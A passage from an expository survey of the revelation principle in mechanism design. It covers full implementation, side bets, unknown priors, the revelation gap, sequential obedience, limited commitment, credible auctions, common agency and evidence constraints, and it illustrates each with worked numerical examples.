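Under these assumptions, honest direct mechanisms are as good as all mechanisms in every environment if and only if $V(S)=\max S$. Whitmeyer therefore calls the revelation principle a "principle of optimism".

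The "if" part is the classical result. For the "only if" part, suppose a designer values some set of payoffs at less than its maximum. Because $V$ is continuous, the designer also values some finite set $F$ at less than its maximum, $b$. Whitmeyer builds a larger reporting game in which the direct mechanism's equilibrium payoffs are exactly those in $F$. The types lie on a circle, and each agent wants to misreport by the same number of steps as the other. Each number of steps gives an equilibrium with its own payoff for the designer, and honesty (zero steps) gives $b$. Adding the message C removes every equilibrium except honesty.

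As in the small example, a direct mechanism with an equilibrium worth $b$ must be the original one. A direct mechanism whose best equilibrium is worth almost $b$ must have a rule close to the original rule. It still has the bad equilibria, because the agents strictly preferred their messages in them and still do after a small change to the rule. The designer therefore values every direct mechanism at least some fixed amount below $b$.

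The theorem concerns what holds in every environment, so a pessimist may lose nothing in a particular one. At the gated bridge with a toll of 3, reporting "urgent" raises a driver's chance of going first by one half, whatever the other driver reports, so honesty is the only equilibrium. But the problem can also arise when agents don't care whether others tell the truth. Whitmeyer proves that the theorem still holds if types are independent and each agent's payoff depends only on the outcome and their own type.

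### Full implementation

A plan is *partially implementable* if some mechanism has an equilibrium that carries it out. It is *fully implementable* if some mechanism has such an equilibrium and has no equilibrium with an unacceptable outcome. *Information About Other Players in Mechanism Design* (Yan, 2024) reviews the main conditions for full implementation.

In work that began in 1977, Eric Maskin studied players who know everything about one another and face a planner who does not. He found that a fully implementable plan must be *monotonic*. Suppose the plan selects an outcome in one state of the world. If the state changes and that outcome does not fall relative to any other in anyone's ranking, the plan must still allow it, because nobody has a new reason to deviate and the messages that produced it are still an equilibrium. With three or more players, monotonicity is also sufficient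 if no single person can block an outcome that everyone else ranks first.

Private types make the problem harder. Whitmeyer credits Thomas Palfrey and Sanjay Srivastava with a 1989 example in which an indirect mechanism fully implements a plan, but every equivalent direct mechanism has additional equilibrium outcomes. In 1990 Dilip Mookherjee and Stefan Reichelstein studied "augmented" revelation mechanisms, which allow messages other than reports of types.

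In 1991 Matthew Jackson proved that a fully implementable plan must satisfy a condition called *Bayesian monotonicity*. For any pattern of lies that would lead to an unacceptable result, some player must be able to ask for an alternative that none of their types would prefer if everyone were honest, but that at least one of their types would strictly prefer if everyone followed the pattern. The planner can then grant the request without tempting anyone to make it when the others are honest. The message C meets this condition because sending it lowers an agent's payoff by ½ if the other is honest, and raises it from 0 to 1 if both would otherwise lie.

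Jackson also proved that the condition is close to sufficient in settings such as exchange economies, where at least two players always want something other than what the plan gives them. But the mechanism in his proof is elaborate. As Yan describes it, players report a type, name a plan and propose alternatives, and can add a list of integers that helps decide who gets their way if messages conflict. The proof is more useful for showing what is possible than as a model for an institution.

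Yan shows that telling players more about one another's types never makes an honest equilibrium easier to obtain, because honesty must then be worthwhile after each piece of news, not just on average. But it can make full implementation possible, because a better-informed player may no longer want to join in a collective lie. So confidentiality, which kept weak traders honest in Myerson's trading example, can also sustain a dishonest equilibrium.

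### Side bets that leave one equilibrium

If the designer can use money, a direct mechanism may be enough after all. Consider a reporting game like the one Whitmeyer uses for agents who care only about the outcome and their own type. Each of two agents has type 1 with probability 0.1 and type 0 otherwise. An agent gets 0 if it tells the truth and the other reports 0, or if it lies and the other reports 1. Otherwise it gets −1. It is an equilibrium for both agents to tell the truth, because most reports are then 0, but it is also an equilibrium for both to lie, because most reports are then 1.

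Now suppose that the agents also make these payments:

| Reports | Payment |
|---|---|
| Both report 1 | Agent 2 pays agent 1 8.10 |
| One reports 1, the other 0 | Agent 1 pays agent 2 0.90 |
| Both report 0 | Agent 2 pays agent 1 0.10 |

If agent 1 is honest, agent 2's payments average zero after either report. For example, reporting 1 costs agent 2 an average of $0.1\times8.10-0.9\times0.90=0$. The same is true for agent 1, so honesty is still an equilibrium with these payments.

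If both agents lied, however, each would report 1 nine times out of ten. An agent 2 of type 0 would then pay an average of 7.20 by lying but receive an average of 0.80 by telling the truth. Switching to the truth would therefore gain the agent 8, which outweighs the 0.80 it would lose in the original game, so lying is no longer an equilibrium. The other possibilities can be ruled out in the same way, so honesty is the only equilibrium.

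Whitmeyer's general proof uses side bets of this kind. He proves that for any equilibrium of any mechanism in which every type is willing to participate, some direct mechanism brings the designer's payoff as close as desired to the payoff in that equilibrium. Honesty is the direct mechanism's only equilibrium, and every type is still willing to participate. The designer's attitude to multiple equilibria therefore makes almost no difference. The result requires that payoffs be separable into money and everything else, that types be independent, that each agent care only about their own type and the outcome, and that different types of an agent value the outcomes differently. The designer must also know the prior and be free to set payments of any size.

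The assumption about what agents care about is essential. In the game with equally likely types, reports of 0 and 1 are equally common whether everyone lies or everyone is honest, so bets on the reports cannot be used to tell the two cases apart. Agents who care only about the outcome and their own type would have no reason to lie when the others do, because the others' reports would look exactly like honest ones.

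This is a strong reply to the problem of multiple equilibria in auctions and similar settings, where people already exchange money. It is weaker if people dislike risk or have little cash. The largest payment in the example is 8.10, in a game where the other payoffs differ by only 1. The designer also needs the prior to set the bets, which average zero only if the assumed probability of each type is correct.

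### A designer who does not know the prior

Suppose a charity can give each household either cash or tools. Only the household knows which would raise its income more, but every household prefers cash. In some districts tools would raise income more for 80 per cent of households, and in others for only 20 per cent. Head office does not know which kind of district it is dealing with, but a local worker who shares its goal does.

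If head office lets the worker decide, 80 per cent of households get the right help in either kind of district. A direct mechanism that asks people only for their types cannot match this, because households would give whatever answer brought them cash, and the worker knows the prior but has no type to report. Head office could send tools to every household, which would be right for 80 per cent of households in some districts and 20 per cent in others, or it could toss a coin and be right half the time in every district.

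Whitmeyer uses an example with this structure to study a designer who knows only a set of possible priors, while the agents know the true one. An honest direct mechanism must then satisfy the honesty inequalities under every possible prior. Whitmeyer proves that direct mechanisms are enough in every environment only if each type has the same beliefs about the others under all the possible priors. If at least two agents have more than one type, this condition allows only one possible prior, so the designer must know it. Even when the condition holds, the designer must judge a mechanism by its best prior as well as its best equilibrium.

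Letting people report the prior along with their types removes the extra problem. Head office could ask the worker about the district. The classical principle then holds again for an optimistic designer.

### The revelation gap

Feng and Hartline (2018), in *An End-to-end Argument in Mechanism Design*, proposed a measure of what a designer loses by asking only for types. A mechanism's guarantee is the lowest ratio, across all priors, of its performance to that of the best mechanism for each prior. The *revelation gap* is the share of the best possible guarantee that the designer loses by using only mechanisms in which people report their types and honesty is an equilibrium under every prior.

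*Robustness in Mechanism Design* shows that this loss can be total when one buyer and one seller trade. A coin toss decides which of them makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If their values are independent, this mechanism achieves at least half of the second-best gains from trade in every equilibrium, without any subsidy.

The article credits the short proof to Ilya Segal. A trader who makes the offer does at least as well as under any other mechanism that the other trader would accept and that needs no subsidy, including the second-best one. Each trader makes the offer half the time and never loses by responding to one, so each expects at least half of what the second-best mechanism would give them. Their expected total gain is therefore at least half of the second-best total.

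The mechanism often does better than this. If both values are uniform between 0 and 1, a buyer offers half their value, and a seller asks for the midpoint between their value and 1. The expected gains from trade are 1/8, which is eight-ninths of the second best.

But some cases are close to one half. Suppose the buyer's value is 100, and the seller's value is at most $z$ with probability $1/(100-z)$, for $z$ between 0 and 99. Every offer in that range brings the buyer an expected profit of 1, so the buyer may offer 0, and the total expected gain is then also 1. A seller who makes the offer asks for 100 and always trades, for an expected gain of about 5.6. The average of the two gains is 59 per cent of the second best. This share falls towards one half as the buyer's value rises with the expected profit held at 1.

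The designer does not need the prior because the traders use it when they choose their offers. A buyer with a value of 0.8 offers 0.4 if the seller's value is uniform between 0 and 1. If the seller's value is uniform between 0 and 0.2, the same buyer offers 0.2, which every seller accepts. The rules are the same in both cases. A mediator who wanted to copy this equilibrium with honest reports would need to know the distribution of the seller's value to turn the reported 0.8 into an offer.

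An honest mechanism that never needs a subsidy cannot guarantee any positive fraction of the gains when the prior is unknown. The prior could put all the probability on any single pair of values, so the mechanism must satisfy the incentive, participation and budget conditions for each pair separately.

Suppose that such a mechanism traded with probability at least $\rho>0$ whenever the buyer's value exceeded the seller's, and take a pair $b>s$ for which the probability is exactly $\rho$. The buyer could claim a value just above $s$, still trade with probability at least $\rho$, and pay barely more than $s$. To keep the buyer honest, the mechanism must therefore leave the buyer a profit of at least $\rho(b-s)$. By the same argument, the seller must also get at least $\rho(b-s)$. Their profits would then total at least $2\rho(b-s)$, but the trade produces only $\rho(b-s)$, so $\rho$ cannot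 be positive.

For example, at a fixed price of 50, a seller with a value of 60 and a buyer with a value of 70 never trade. McAfee's guarantee for fixed prices avoided this problem because whoever set the price knew the two medians.

The gap is smaller in other problems. The table shows the best known bounds from *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, as fractions of what a designer who knew the prior could achieve.

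| Problem | Honest mechanisms | All mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Gains from trade between a buyer and a seller | 0 | At least 0.5 |
| Welfare from one item, for bidders with equal, known budgets | Between 0.37 and 0.99 | 1 |
| Revenue from one buyer, given one sample from the buyer's value distribution | Between 0.644 and 0.648 | Between 0.772 and 0.931 |

The last two rows cover only distributions that meet standard regularity conditions. In the budget problem, the best mechanism is an auction in which all bidders, including the losers, pay their bids. Feng and Hartline show that its equilibrium is optimal whatever the prior, while truthful mechanisms lose at least about 1 per cent.

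*Revelation Gap for Pricing from Samples* (2021) introduced the revenue problem as the first canonical example for revenue. The seller has seen one random draw from the distribution of the buyer's value and offers the item at 0.824 times that draw. The buyer knows the distribution but must accept or refuse before learning the draw, so they accept only if their value is at least 0.824 times the distribution's average. The outcome therefore depends on the average, although the seller does not know it.

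All these guarantees rely on agents knowing the prior, and a buyer who misjudges the seller's distribution may make poor offers. If the agents know the prior, the designer could ask them for it and cross-check their answers. Implementation theorists have designed such mechanisms that come arbitrarily close to the second best. Feng and Hartline reply that these mechanisms are fragile and impractical and depend on taking Bayes-Nash equilibrium "too literally". The size of the revelation gap therefore depends partly on which mechanisms one considers realistic. The comparison is most useful for a platform that must apply one simple rule to many markets, as eBay does when it lets sellers set their own terms.

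### Advice when players expect the worst

A mediator who only recommends actions also faces multiple equilibria, and cannot use side bets to solve this problem. If the players already know everything relevant about the game, advice cannot remove any of its Nash equilibria, because the players can always ignore it. In the game with payoffs of (4, 4) at bottom-left, one Nash equilibrium gives the players a total of 5, so no advice can guarantee a higher total, even though the best correlated equilibrium gives 6.67.

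This makes direct recommendations sufficient for a complete pessimist, who can do no better than recommend the worst Nash equilibrium. In *What it is to Obey*, Whitmeyer proves that direct recommendations are sufficient for both the pessimist and the optimist in games of complete information, but not always for a designer who averages the best and worst payoffs. If the state of the world is uncertain, they are sufficient in every game only for the optimist. The designer can then use information to change players' beliefs about their payoffs, which may remove a bad equilibrium.

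In *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2020) study how to do this when each player chooses between two actions, one of which becomes more attractive as more of the others take it. In their main example, two players decide whether to invest. Investing costs 7 for player 1 and 8 for player 2. An investor gets 3 if the other player also invests, plus 9 if the state is good. Good and bad states are equally likely. Only the designer sees the state, and the designer wants as many players as possible to invest.

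If the designer can count on the best equilibrium, it is best to recommend that player 1 always invest, and that player 2 invest whenever the state is good and 80 per cent of the time when it is bad. Both are willing to obey, and the expected number of investors is 1.9. But if each expects the other not to invest, neither wants to, so the same advice also has an equilibrium with no investment.

To rule this out, a plan must satisfy *sequential obedience*. Suppose the designer invites players to invest one at a time, in an order that may be random. Each invited player must strictly prefer to invest, even though they don't know their place in the order and expect only those invited earlier to invest.

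Suppose the designer invites both players whenever the state is good and half the time when it is bad. Given an invitation, the state is good with probability two-thirds. Player 1 then loses 1 on average by investing alone and gains 2 if the other invests too, while player 2 loses 2 or gains 1. If player 1 comes first two-thirds of the time, both exactly break even:

$$\tfrac23(-1)+\tfrac13(2)=0,\qquad \tfrac13(-2)+\tfrac23(1)=0 .$$

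Inviting them slightly less often in the bad state makes both strictly willing.

The players still act at the same time, so the designer has to convey the order through private signals. Each invited player receives a number. The two numbers are consecutive, except that in the good state there is a small chance that both are 1. A player who receives 1 is almost sure that the state is good and invests whatever the other does. A player who receives 2 knows that the other has 1 or 3, and finds investing worthwhile even if a player with 3 would not invest. The same reasoning applies to 3 and each higher number in turn, so every invited player invests.

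| What the designer sends | Expected investors, best equilibrium | Expected investors, worst equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations designed for the best equilibrium | 1.9 | 0 |
| A public signal, always in the good state and half the time in the bad | 1.5 | 0 |
| Private numbered signals | Just under 1.5 | Just under 1.5 |

Like the message C, the numbers eliminate the bad equilibrium. A direct recommendation to invest would leave them out because they do not change what the player should do, and the bad equilibrium would then return.

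Morris and colleagues prove that any outcome a designer can secure in the worst equilibrium must satisfy both ordinary and sequential obedience. The two conditions are also sufficient if there is a state in which everyone would want to invest whatever the others do, and if the outcome has everyone investing in that state with positive probability. Finding the best plan is then a linear program, as it was for ordinary recommendations.

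*Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities* (Farhadi and Chli, 2026) applies sequential obedience to vaccination and the adoption of new technology. The best plan in its model gives each state a score. Everyone acts in the states that score high enough and nobody acts in the rest, though the plan may use a lottery in one borderline state. Plans that satisfy only ordinary obedience would produce higher welfare if people followed them, but cautious people would not. A health authority that relied on such a plan could therefore overestimate how many people would be vaccinated, even if everyone understood and believed its advice.

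## Designers who cannot commit, rival designers and limited messages

The health authority in that model keeps to its plan after it learns the state, and no rival agency sends signals. The proof of the revelation principle likewise assumes that the mediator keeps to its plan and has no rivals, and that people can make any report, true or false, at no cost. Without these assumptions, some outcomes are possible that no ordinary honest mechanism can reproduce.

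### Employers who act on what they learn

Bester and Strausz (2003), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and Noisy Communication*, describe an employer who can promise a wage but not a working speed. The worker is equally likely to be slow or quick. At speed $y$, a slow worker produces $10y-y^2$ for the employer and bears a cost of $y^2/5$. A quick worker produces $10y-y^2/4$ at a cost of $y^2/6$. After promising the wage, an employer who thinks the worker is slow with probability $p$ chooses the speed $20/(1+3p)$. This speed is 5 if the employer is certain the worker is slow, 20 if the employer is certain the worker is quick, and 8 if the employer has learned nothing.

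With commitment, the employer would set speeds of 4.1 and 12 and earn 40.1 on average. Without it, a quick worker who tells the truth has to work at speed 20. The employer must then raise the wage to 67.5 to make honesty worthwhile, and earns only 26.25. The employer would do better to ask workers nothing, pay everyone 12.8 and set a speed of 8, which would earn it 27.2.

The proof fails at the step where the mediator turns a true type back into an old, vaguer message, because an employer who has seen the type cannot forget it. Bester and Strausz (2001), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, proved a weaker principle for a single agent. The employer still needs only one message for each type to get the best outcome it can, and honesty is still among the agent's best strategies, but the agent may not always be honest.

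In the example, the employer offers 5 to a worker who claims to be slow and 20 to one who claims to be quick. Quick workers tell the truth, and slow workers lie half the time. A worker who claims to be quick therefore has a one-in-three chance of being slow, and the employer sets a speed of 10. Slow workers are willing to lie half the time because they break even whether they lie or tell the truth. The employer earns 27.5, the most it can get if the worker speaks to it directly and only once.

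The employer can do better if the worker reports through a device. The worker reports honestly to the device, which always passes on "quick" but changes "slow" to "quick" about 20 per cent of the time. The employer sees only the device's message.

| Arrangement | Speeds | Employer's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Employer commits to speeds | 4.1 and 12 | 40.1 |
| Noisy device | 5 and 13.3 | 28.7 |
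| Worker lies at random | 5 and 10 | 27.5 |
| No reports | 8 | 27.2 |
| Full honesty, no commitment | 5 and 20 | 26.25 |

The device helps because a worker who reports to it need only prefer one lottery to the other. Without it, a worwho randomises must be indifferent between the two results. Under the best device, a slow worker gains 1 when the message is "slow" and loses 4 when it is "quick". Slow workers would not choose the "quick" message themselves, but they accept a one-in-five risk of it.

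The device also simplifies the mathematics. If one can rank the worker's possible types by how hard they find the work, ten types require 19 constraints instead of 100. But the device's gain in profit is small compared with what the employer loses by being unable to commit, and it requires the employer to commit to leaving the worker's original report unread.

### Several informed agents

Bester and Strausz pointed out in their working paper that the weaker principle does not carry over to several agents. A single agent who randomises is indifferent among the messages he uses, so the designer can drop surplus messages and make the ones it likes best more likely, but a second agent may not be indifferent to the change. *Imperfect commitment and the revelation principle* (Evans and Reiche, 2008) showed that payments between the parties solve the problem if only one of the agents has private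 information, but not if two or more do.

In the earlier example of a buyer and a seller with private, uniformly distributed values, the second-best mechanism ruled out any trade with gains below ¼. Eilat and Pauzner (2021), in *Bilateral trade with a benevolent intermediary*, consider an intermediary who wants to maximise the gains from trade and cannot commit to blocking trades that would produce gains. If the seller reported a value of 0.5 and the buyer reported 0.6, this intermediary would let the trade go ahead, so the traders would have less reason to be honest.

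Under their repaired principle, the intermediary asks each trader to report honestly which range their value lies in. With uniform values, the best plan has only two ranges, above and below ½. If both traders report "above", the expected gain from trade is zero, so the intermediary is willing to refuse the trade. Trade happens only when the seller reports "below" and the buyer reports "above". This plan yields 75 per cent of the first-best gains, the same as a fixed price of ½. Under commitment, the figure is 84 per cent. For other distributions, the intermediary may beat the best fixed price, but it never reaches the second best.

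### When a mediator helps

Mitusch and Strausz (2004), in *Mediation in Situations of Conflict and Limited Commitment*, work out when a mediator helps someone who cannot commit to anything. Suppose a firm's owner wants to spend nothing on reorganising a healthy division and 10 on a failing one. The division's manager knows its condition and wants the owner to spend 2 if it is healthy and 4 if it is failing. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between what it wants spent and what the owner spends, so an owner who believes the division is failing with probability $\rho$ spends $10\rho$.

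Full honesty is impossible because the manager of a failing division prefers spending of 0 to spending of 10. Direct talk can still convey something if the manager of a healthy division sometimes reports that it is failing. That manager must be indifferent between the results of the two reports, and a manager who wants spending of 2 is indifferent between 0 and 4. The owner will spend 4 only after concluding that the chance of failure is 40 per cent, which can happen only if the chance was lower before the report.

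A mediator can recommend 0 or 8 instead. It recommends 8 whenever the division is failing, and also for just enough healthy divisions that an owner who hears "8" believes there is an 80 per cent chance that the division is failing. The manager of a failing division finds 0 and 8 equally bad, so is willing to be honest. The manager of a healthy division much prefers 0 and is most likely to get it by being honest.

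| Chance that the division is failing | Owner's loss with no communication | With direct talk | With a mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| 40% | 24 | 24 | 8 |
| 60% | 24 | 24 | 12 |
| 90% | 9 | 9 | 9 |

This fits Mitusch and Strausz's general result that a mediator helps if a conflict of interest is possible but not too likely. The mediator's value first rises and then falls as conflict becomes more likely. They suggest this is one reason firms hire consultants. They also point to Kofi Annan's mission to Baghdad in February 1998, which produced a deal after direct talks had failed, even though the United States had not promised to accept one. That case fits the theory but is a weak test of it, since Annan may have succeeded for many other reasons.

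### Deciding what the designer will learn

*Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (Doval and Skreta, 2018) turned this idea into a general principle for one informed agent. The designer can commit to the current mechanism but not to later ones. In the paper's repaired version of the revelation principle, the agent honestly reports a type, and the mechanism produces a belief, which is a probability for each possible type. The mechanism then chooses the current outcome based only on that belief. The designer sees the belief and the outcome but never the report, and the belief is correct given everything the designer has seen.

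For the divided firm, the designer can end up believing that the division is failing with probability 0 or with probability 0.8. If the prior is 0.4, each belief must come up half the time, because beliefs have to average out to the prior. The usual constraints on honesty and participation also apply, and whatever the designer does next must be its best choice given its belief.

The mechanism could instead recommend what the designer should do now and later. But over an unlimited horizon, the recommendation would have to mention future mechanisms, which contain recommendations about later mechanisms, without end. A belief avoids this regress because it sums up everything the designer has learned about the agent. The players may still need a public lottery to coordinate on what happens next.

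Skreta found in 2006 that a seller who cannot commit to future prices should post a price in each period, but that result covered only mechanisms in which the seller sees the buyer's message. The new principle also covers mechanisms that hide the message, and with these the seller can earn more by rationing, which means that a willing buyer gets the good only with some probability. Doval and Skreta (2019), in *Optimal mechanism for the sale of a durable good*, link the seller's problem to that of a person whose later selves want something different, and use solutions to that person's problem to solve the seller's.

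### Auctioneers who misstate bids

Some designers break the rules whenever nobody could catch them. In a sealed second-price auction with bids of 6 and 2, the auctioneer can tell the winner that the other bid was 5.9, and the winner has no way to check. Bidders who expect this will bid less than their values, as they would if the winner paid the winning bid.

Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li studied such auctioneers in 2020, assuming that the auctioneer talks to each bidder separately. They call an auction *credible* if the auctioneer never gains from a deviation that no bidder could detect. In the standard setting with independent private values, they proved a trilemma. An auction that maximises revenue can have any two of these properties, but not all three:

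- Each bidder sends a single sealed bid.
- Honesty is a dominant strategy.
- The auction is credible.

A first-price auction with a suitable reserve price does not make honest bidding a dominant strategy, and a second-price auction is not credible. An ascending auction, in which the price rises until one bidder is left, requires more than a single bid.

The ascending auction is credible because a fake bid can lose the sale. Suppose values are uniform between 0 and 1 and the last rival drops out at 0.6. If the auctioneer invents bids up to 0.7, the remaining bidder will stay in only if their value is above 0.7, which has probability 0.75. The expected revenue is then $0.75\times0.7=0.525$, less than the 0.6 the auctioneer would get by selling immediately.

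Under the ordinary revelation principle, ascending and second-price auctions count as the same plan, because both reduce to a direct mechanism in which the winner pays the second-highest value. But running that mechanism requires collecting every value before setting the price, which gives the auctioneer an opportunity to cheat.

### Agents who deal with several principals

When two principals deal with the same agent, the agent knows something besides their own type, namely what each principal has offered.

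Suppose two principals face the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each of them 2 and mutual defection gives each 1. They share one agent, who has no private information and gains 1 if the principals choose the same action. In a direct mechanism, an agent reports only a type, and this agent has just one to report. Without lotteries, each principal can therefore only fix an action, and both defect.

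If each principal instead gives the agent a menu of "cooperate" and "defect" and lets it choose on the principal's behalf, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. The agent chooses "cooperate" from both menus. If one principal withdraws its menu and defects, the agent chooses "defect" from the other menu, and the deviating principal gets 1 instead of 2. The agent never chooses "defect" in equilibrium, but if the principals drop that unused option from their menus, the threat disappears.

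Michael Peters in 2001 and David Martimort and Lars Stole in 2002 proved that principals who share one agent can achieve any equilibrium outcome of more elaborate communication by offering menus of outcomes and letting the agent choose. Direct mechanisms can fail to produce an equilibrium. Martimort and Stole (2001) found in *Common Agency Equilibria with Discrete Mechanisms and Discrete Types* that this happens when the agent regards the activities two principals control as substitutes. Indirect mechanisms may then restore an equilibrium.

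With several shared agents, menus no longer suffice, because each principal's decision may depend on what all the agents report. A principal could ask them to describe its rivals' mechanisms as well as their own types. But a rival's mechanism may respond to descriptions of the first principal's mechanism, so the descriptions never end. Larry Epstein and Peters solved this problem in 1999 by constructing a *universal type space*, a language rich enough to describe every mechanism, including those that use the language. Under their version of the revelation principle, principals can limit themselves to mechanisms that accept reports in this language.

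The construction is hard to use directly, but Takuro Yamashita found a simpler one in 2010. Each principal asks the agents which direct mechanism it should run, and runs the one they name if all, or all but one, agree. When a rival deviates, the agents recommend the mechanisms that punish it most, and with at least three agents, no single agent can block the punishment. Almost any incentive-compatible outcome is therefore an equilibrium as long as each principal gets more than a certain minimum, so the theory rules out very little. Han and Leal (2024) tested a related scheme in the laboratory, in which agents report which principal has deviated. The agents usually told the truth, although they could have gained by agreeing on a lie.

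### Private messages from principals

All these mechanisms let agents speak privately to principals but not the reverse. In *Private Communication in Competing Mechanism Games*, Attar, Campioni and Piaser (2019) give an example with two principals and three agents in which none of the equilibria that Yamashita's method supports survives once each principal can also send private signals to the agents. By telling the agents different things about its decision, a principal can disrupt the coordinated behaviour that would otherwise have punished it.

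In *Keeping the Agents in the Dark*, Attar, Campioni and colleagues (2025) show that this also matters when agents take no actions of their own. A principal that tells only one agent how its mechanism will work can persuade that agent not to join in the punishment. Auctioneers who reveal the reserve price to only some bidders may benefit in this way.

Private signals can also make new outcomes possible. Suppose a principal has chosen 0 or 1. It gives the first agent a random 0 or 1 and tells the second agent whether that digit matches its choice. Neither agent alone learns the choice, so neither can exploit it, but a second principal who hears from both can work it out and coordinate with the first principal.

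Attar and colleagues prove a new revelation principle that covers such signals. Each agent reports an *extended type*, which is their own type plus the signals they received from the other principals. One round of signals followed by one round of reports is enough, however long the original conversation was. Honest reporting is again an equilibrium, but the principals still have to design those signals.

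### Rival firms with separate staff

In his 1982 article, Myerson considered several principals, such as competing firms, who each have their own agents. Each agent hears only from their own principal, so none can report on a rival's offer. Forges and colleagues explain that the revelation principle therefore holds within each firm if the other firms' mechanisms are taken as given. But Myerson found that there may be no set of mechanisms in which each is a best response to the others.

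In his example, each of two firms has an owner and one manager, whose type is A or B with equal probability. The owner can choose action A, action B or a safe action. An action that matches the manager's type gives the owner 6 and the manager 1. The safe action gives the owner 5 and the manager 0. A mismatch gives the owner 0 and the manager $z$, which depends on the other firm's action. In firm 1, $z$ is 1 if firm 2 takes the safe action and 2 otherwise. In firm 2, $z$ is 2 if firm 1 takes the safe action and 1 otherwise.

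If firm 2 always plays safe, manager 1 has no reason to lie, so owner 1 asks for the type and matches it. Manager 2 then has no reason to lie either, so owner 2 also matches. But owner 2's matching makes $z$ equal to 2 in firm 1, so manager 1 would lie, and owner 1 plays safe instead. Manager 2 would then lie, so owner 2 plays safe, and the cycle starts again. Randomising does not end the cycle, because even a tiny chance that firm 2 does not play safe makes manager 1 want to lie.

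Myerson therefore proposed a *quasi-equilibrium*, in which an owner may pass up a better mechanism if arbitrarily small changes in the other firm's mechanism would make the better one no longer incentive-compatible. He proved that a quasi-equilibrium always exists when there are finitely many types and decisions. In this example, it is a quasi-equilibrium for both owners to always play safe.

Roberson (2026), in *Interacting Principal-Agent Games*, relaxes the managers' incentive constraints instead. Each owner chooses the best mechanism under which a manager can expect to gain at most a small amount $\varepsilon$ by deviating. Under broad conditions, such an equilibrium exists for every positive $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 in Myerson's example, owner 1 can match the manager's type half the time and owner 2 10 per cent of the time, with both otherwise playing safe. They then earn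 5.5 and 5.1 respectively.

Roberson reports that Attar, Campioni and Piaser showed in 2023 that the example also has an equilibrium if we drop Myerson's assumption that a firm's staff will play whichever equilibrium its owner prefers after the owner changes the mechanism. Richer messages would not have produced one, since direct mechanisms were already enough inside each firm.

### Types that people can partly prove

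The proof also assumes that any type can imitate any other. Jerry Green and Laffont showed in 1986 what can happen when evidence limits the lies people can tell. In an example with the same structure as theirs, job applicants have ability 1, 2 or 3, and each can pass the test for their own level or the one above. The employer wants to hire everyone of ability 2 or 3 and nobody of ability 1. All the applicants want the job.

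If the employer asks applicants to take the test for their true level, it must hire those who pass test 2. Applicants of ability 1 can also pass that test, so no honest direct mechanism works. But the employer can get exactly what it wants by hiring only those who pass test 3. Applicants of ability 2 then exaggerate their level and get the job, while those of ability 1 cannot pass the test.

Green and Laffont's *nested range condition* rules out such cases. It says that if type A can pass as B, and B can pass as C, then A can also pass as C. The original proof works again under this condition. Suppose type B's old message was "C". The honest mechanism gives B the same outcome for saying "B". A gains nothing by also saying "B", because A could have got that outcome by saying "C" under the old mechanism and chose not to.

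The condition holds if people can exaggerate without limit, or if they can hide ability but not fake it. It fails where exaggerating gets harder the further a claim is from the truth, as is probably the case with many exams, audits and medical tests. In such cases, an employer may do better by setting a standard that it expects people to meet by exaggerating.

### Reports that are too long

An honest report may be too long to send, even when a person is free to send any message. Someone bidding for combinations of 30 items has more than a billion of them to value. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm argued in 2004 that such limits undermine both parts of the revelation principle, which are that people report everything in a single step and that they report honestly.

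They showed that asking questions in stages can reduce an exponential amount of communication to a linear amount. Suppose one person knows a code of 20 binary digits, and another knows whether each of the 1,048,576 boxes labelled with these codes is empty. If both must report everything at once, the second person has to describe every box. If the first person reports the code first, the second only has to report whether that box is empty, so 21 digits are enough.

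In some settings, finding the outcome of the best honest mechanism is an NP-complete problem, which no known algorithm solves efficiently in every case. Conitzer and Sandholm argue against honesty in such settings by constructing a dishonest mechanism that moves this problem from the designer to one of the agents. The designer does as well as under the best honest mechanism if the agent can solve the problem, and strictly better if the agent can't, because the agent then fails to find the most profitable lie. Their result shows that such cases exist, but to rely on this advantage, a designer would need to know that the agent has no better computer.

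### Contracts that are too complex

Contracts also cost more to write and enforce when they cover more contingencies. Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1997), in *Contract Complexity, Incentives, and the Value of Delegation*, show that delegation can do better than central control when a contract may list only a limited number of contingencies. A manager who makes the decisions can use everything they know, including details the contract has no room for. Melumad et al. call this the *flexibility gain*. Delegation also causes a *control loss*, because a manager who hires others tries to underpay them and so hires them too seldom.

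Suppose an owner needs one part, which either a manager or a subcontractor can make. Each privately knows their own cost, and both costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 100. If the owner runs everything and each of them can send only one of two words, the contract has four contingencies. If the manager decides, the contract needs at most two, "make" and "buy".

| Arrangement | Owner's expected spending |
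|---|---|
| Both report at once, with two possible words each | 70.4 |
| Manager reports first, then the subcontractor | 68.8 |
| Manager decides, for a flat fee of 75 | 75 |
| Manager decides, for 50 plus half the price of a purchased part | 66.7 |
| Both report their exact costs | 66.7 |

Under the flat fee, a manager whose cost is 60 offers the subcontractor only 30 and makes the part if the subcontractor refuses, which is the control loss. If the owner reimburses half the price, the same manager offers 60, so the cheaper of the two always makes the part. The simpler contract performs as well as a mechanism with unlimited reports.

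Melumad and colleagues prove that, in their model, delegation does at least as well as central control for any limit on contingencies, and strictly better under some further conditions. The result requires that everyone is risk-neutral, that the manager and subordinate do not collude, and that the owner can see what the manager contributes. If the owner could not tell whether the manager had made or bought the part, the owner could not reimburse purchases. With the flat fee, delegation would be worse than either form of central control.

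### Can a richer model rescue the principle?

Defenders of the revelation principle can reply that each of these failures comes from describing the environment wrongly. An employer who chooses a speed after hearing a report is a player with an action, not a mediator. Myerson's 1982 model covers this case if one adds a separate mediator and requires the employer to obey its recommendations. An applicant's type includes the tests they can pass, so an applicant of ability 2 can honestly say so and also show a pass in test 3. If an agent has seen a rival's offer, the agent's type includes that offer.

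This reply is useful when the larger description is still small enough to work with. The employer's problem needed only two types and two messages, and treating the employer as a player led to the best noisy device. The beliefs in Doval and Skreta's version are equally simple, since with two types a belief is a single number. Their version also led to better selling mechanisms than the older approach had.

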